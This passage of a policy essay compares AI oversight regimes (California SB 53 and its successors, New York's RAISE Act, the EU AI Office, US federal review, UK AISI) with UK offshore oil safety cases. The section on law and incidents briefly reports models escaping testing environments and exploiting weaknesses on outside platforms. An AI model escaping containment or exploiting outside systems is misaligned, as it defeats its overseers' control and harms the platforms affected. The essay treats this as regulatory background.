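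Those audits would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols, so even the stronger version of SB 53 left the content of frameworks to the companies. The veto of SB 1047 matters more here. The legislature passed a bill with a substantive safety standard, the governor rejected it, and his experts then gave reasons for preferring disclosure. This is good evidence that California chose disclosure deliberately rather than relying on it for lack of a mandate. It doesn't show what British or federal officials were thinking, although Michelle Donelan had made a similar argument to MPs in 2023.

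### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom changed his position after the incidents of summer 2026. That September, he signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

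Both laws help create a profession of reviewers. An auditor registered under AB 1405 would review compliance. A verification organisation under SB 813 could also consider whether a model is safe, which might involve testing it as well as reading about it. Officials would oversee the reviewers, much as Brundage and his colleagues had proposed.

In November, California's government recommended making outside oversight mandatory. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Under the recommendations, independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

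These recommendations would replace much of the reasoning behind SB 53. If the state set a baseline, a reviewer could judge whether a framework fell short of a public standard. Newsom criticised the federal government for leaving AI regulation to the companies, which he likened to leaving "the fox to guard the henhouse". SB 53, which he signed, also let the companies decide what their frameworks should promise. Defenders of "trust but verify" could fairly reply that the approach is working as intended, because the state saw what happened under the first law and is now proposing a stricter one.

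These are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will have to decide what to do with them. Somebody would also have to write the baseline standards, which governments have been putting off since the Seoul summit.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. That office could become the first in the US to comment regularly on named companies' frameworks. New York's legislators, like California's, first passed a version that would have barred the release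 of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule was removed during negotiations with the governor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in 2025 that legislators from both parties had introduced bills in Illinois and Michigan that would mandate third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

The federal government instead reviewed models in 2026, apparently without any law requiring companies to submit a framework. The suspension of Anthropic's models and the delay to AISI's testing show that it has more practical control than California over who gets new models. But the administration hasn't published the standard it applies. A government can therefore be closely involved in decisions about AI models without evaluating the companies' policies.

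### Offshore safety cases

British officials do routinely judge the content of company safety documents in the offshore oil and gas industry. Nobody may operate an installation in UK waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, a document in which the operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, estimates the risks, and shows that its safeguards and management are adequate. Specialist inspectors read the safety case, ask questions and can refuse to accept it.

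The system dates from the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, including that every installation should have a safety case. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator.

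Officials could do this work partly because they had a legal standard to apply. Since 1974, British employers have had to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it was worth. The Health and Safety Executive also treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that any large group of workers should face. An inspector who thinks a platform needs another firewall can argue from these standards, whereas AISI's researchers have no comparable standards.

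Inspectors can also draw on decades of engineering knowledge about how gas burns, how steel fails in a fire and how long people need to reach a lifeboat. The platform stays much the same from year to year, so an accepted safety case remains useful, and the operator has to review it thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator charges operators for its inspectors' time, so a larger workload brings in more money. The operator can't start production until the regulator accepts the safety case, so it has a strong reason to answer questions.

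The offshore regulator has also dealt with the fear of endorsing companies. By accepting a safety case, it says that the operator's approach should be good enough if carried out as described. It doesn't guarantee that the platform is safe, and the operator stays legally responsible. After an accident, people would still ask why the regulator had accepted the safety case, but Parliament gave it that responsibility, along with the power to inspect and to stop production.

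The comparison with AI is imperfect. AISI's own researchers wrote that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for a frontier model, and companies replace their models far more often than oil firms replace platforms. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a safety case is sound. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had treated it as a box-ticking exercise.

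Even so, oil firms couldn't prove in 1992 that every estimate in their safety cases was right. Parliament had still required them to argue that their operations were safe, and had required an official to be willing to reject that argument.

### Law and serious incidents

The law changed in 2026, but serious incidents also came to light that year, so it is hard to say how much officials did because of their new powers and how much because of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Newsom's office explained its November proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In the offshore oil industry, too, officials got the power to reject a safety case only after 167 people had died.

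The timing helps somewhat to separate the effect of a law from the effect of incidents. SB 53 was in force for about half a year before the breach, and no Californian official is known to have assessed a framework's content in that time. Britain had the incidents but no such law. Its ministers and MPs became more critical, but AISI didn't publish a review of a named framework. The EU had both and went furthest. It could ask questions that companies had to answer, and investigations were possible, but these powers were used or intended mostly for incidents and conduct. Only offshore inspectors are required to judge whether a safety document is good enough.

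| Regime | Power to review | Staff | Agreed standard | Known judgement of a named document's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Over 100 technical staff | None | None, apart from a minister's praise for parts of Google's framework |
| EU, AI Act | Can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies | 145 in the AI Office, including 38 in its safety team | Partial: frameworks must be "state of the art", but companies set their own risk criteria | None published |
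| California, SB 53 | Can sue over missing frameworks, false statements and broken promises, but not weak content | Ten posts proposed across two departments | None yet; the state proposed a baseline in November 2026 | None known |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office will assess large developers from 2027 | Not yet known | None for how much risk is acceptable | Not yet in force |
| US federal model review | Has delayed and suspended models; no known duty to review frameworks | CAISI, probably fewer than 80 | None published | None published |
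| UK offshore safety cases | Must accept the document before operation | Specialist inspectors, whose time operators pay for | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Yes, for every installation in operation |
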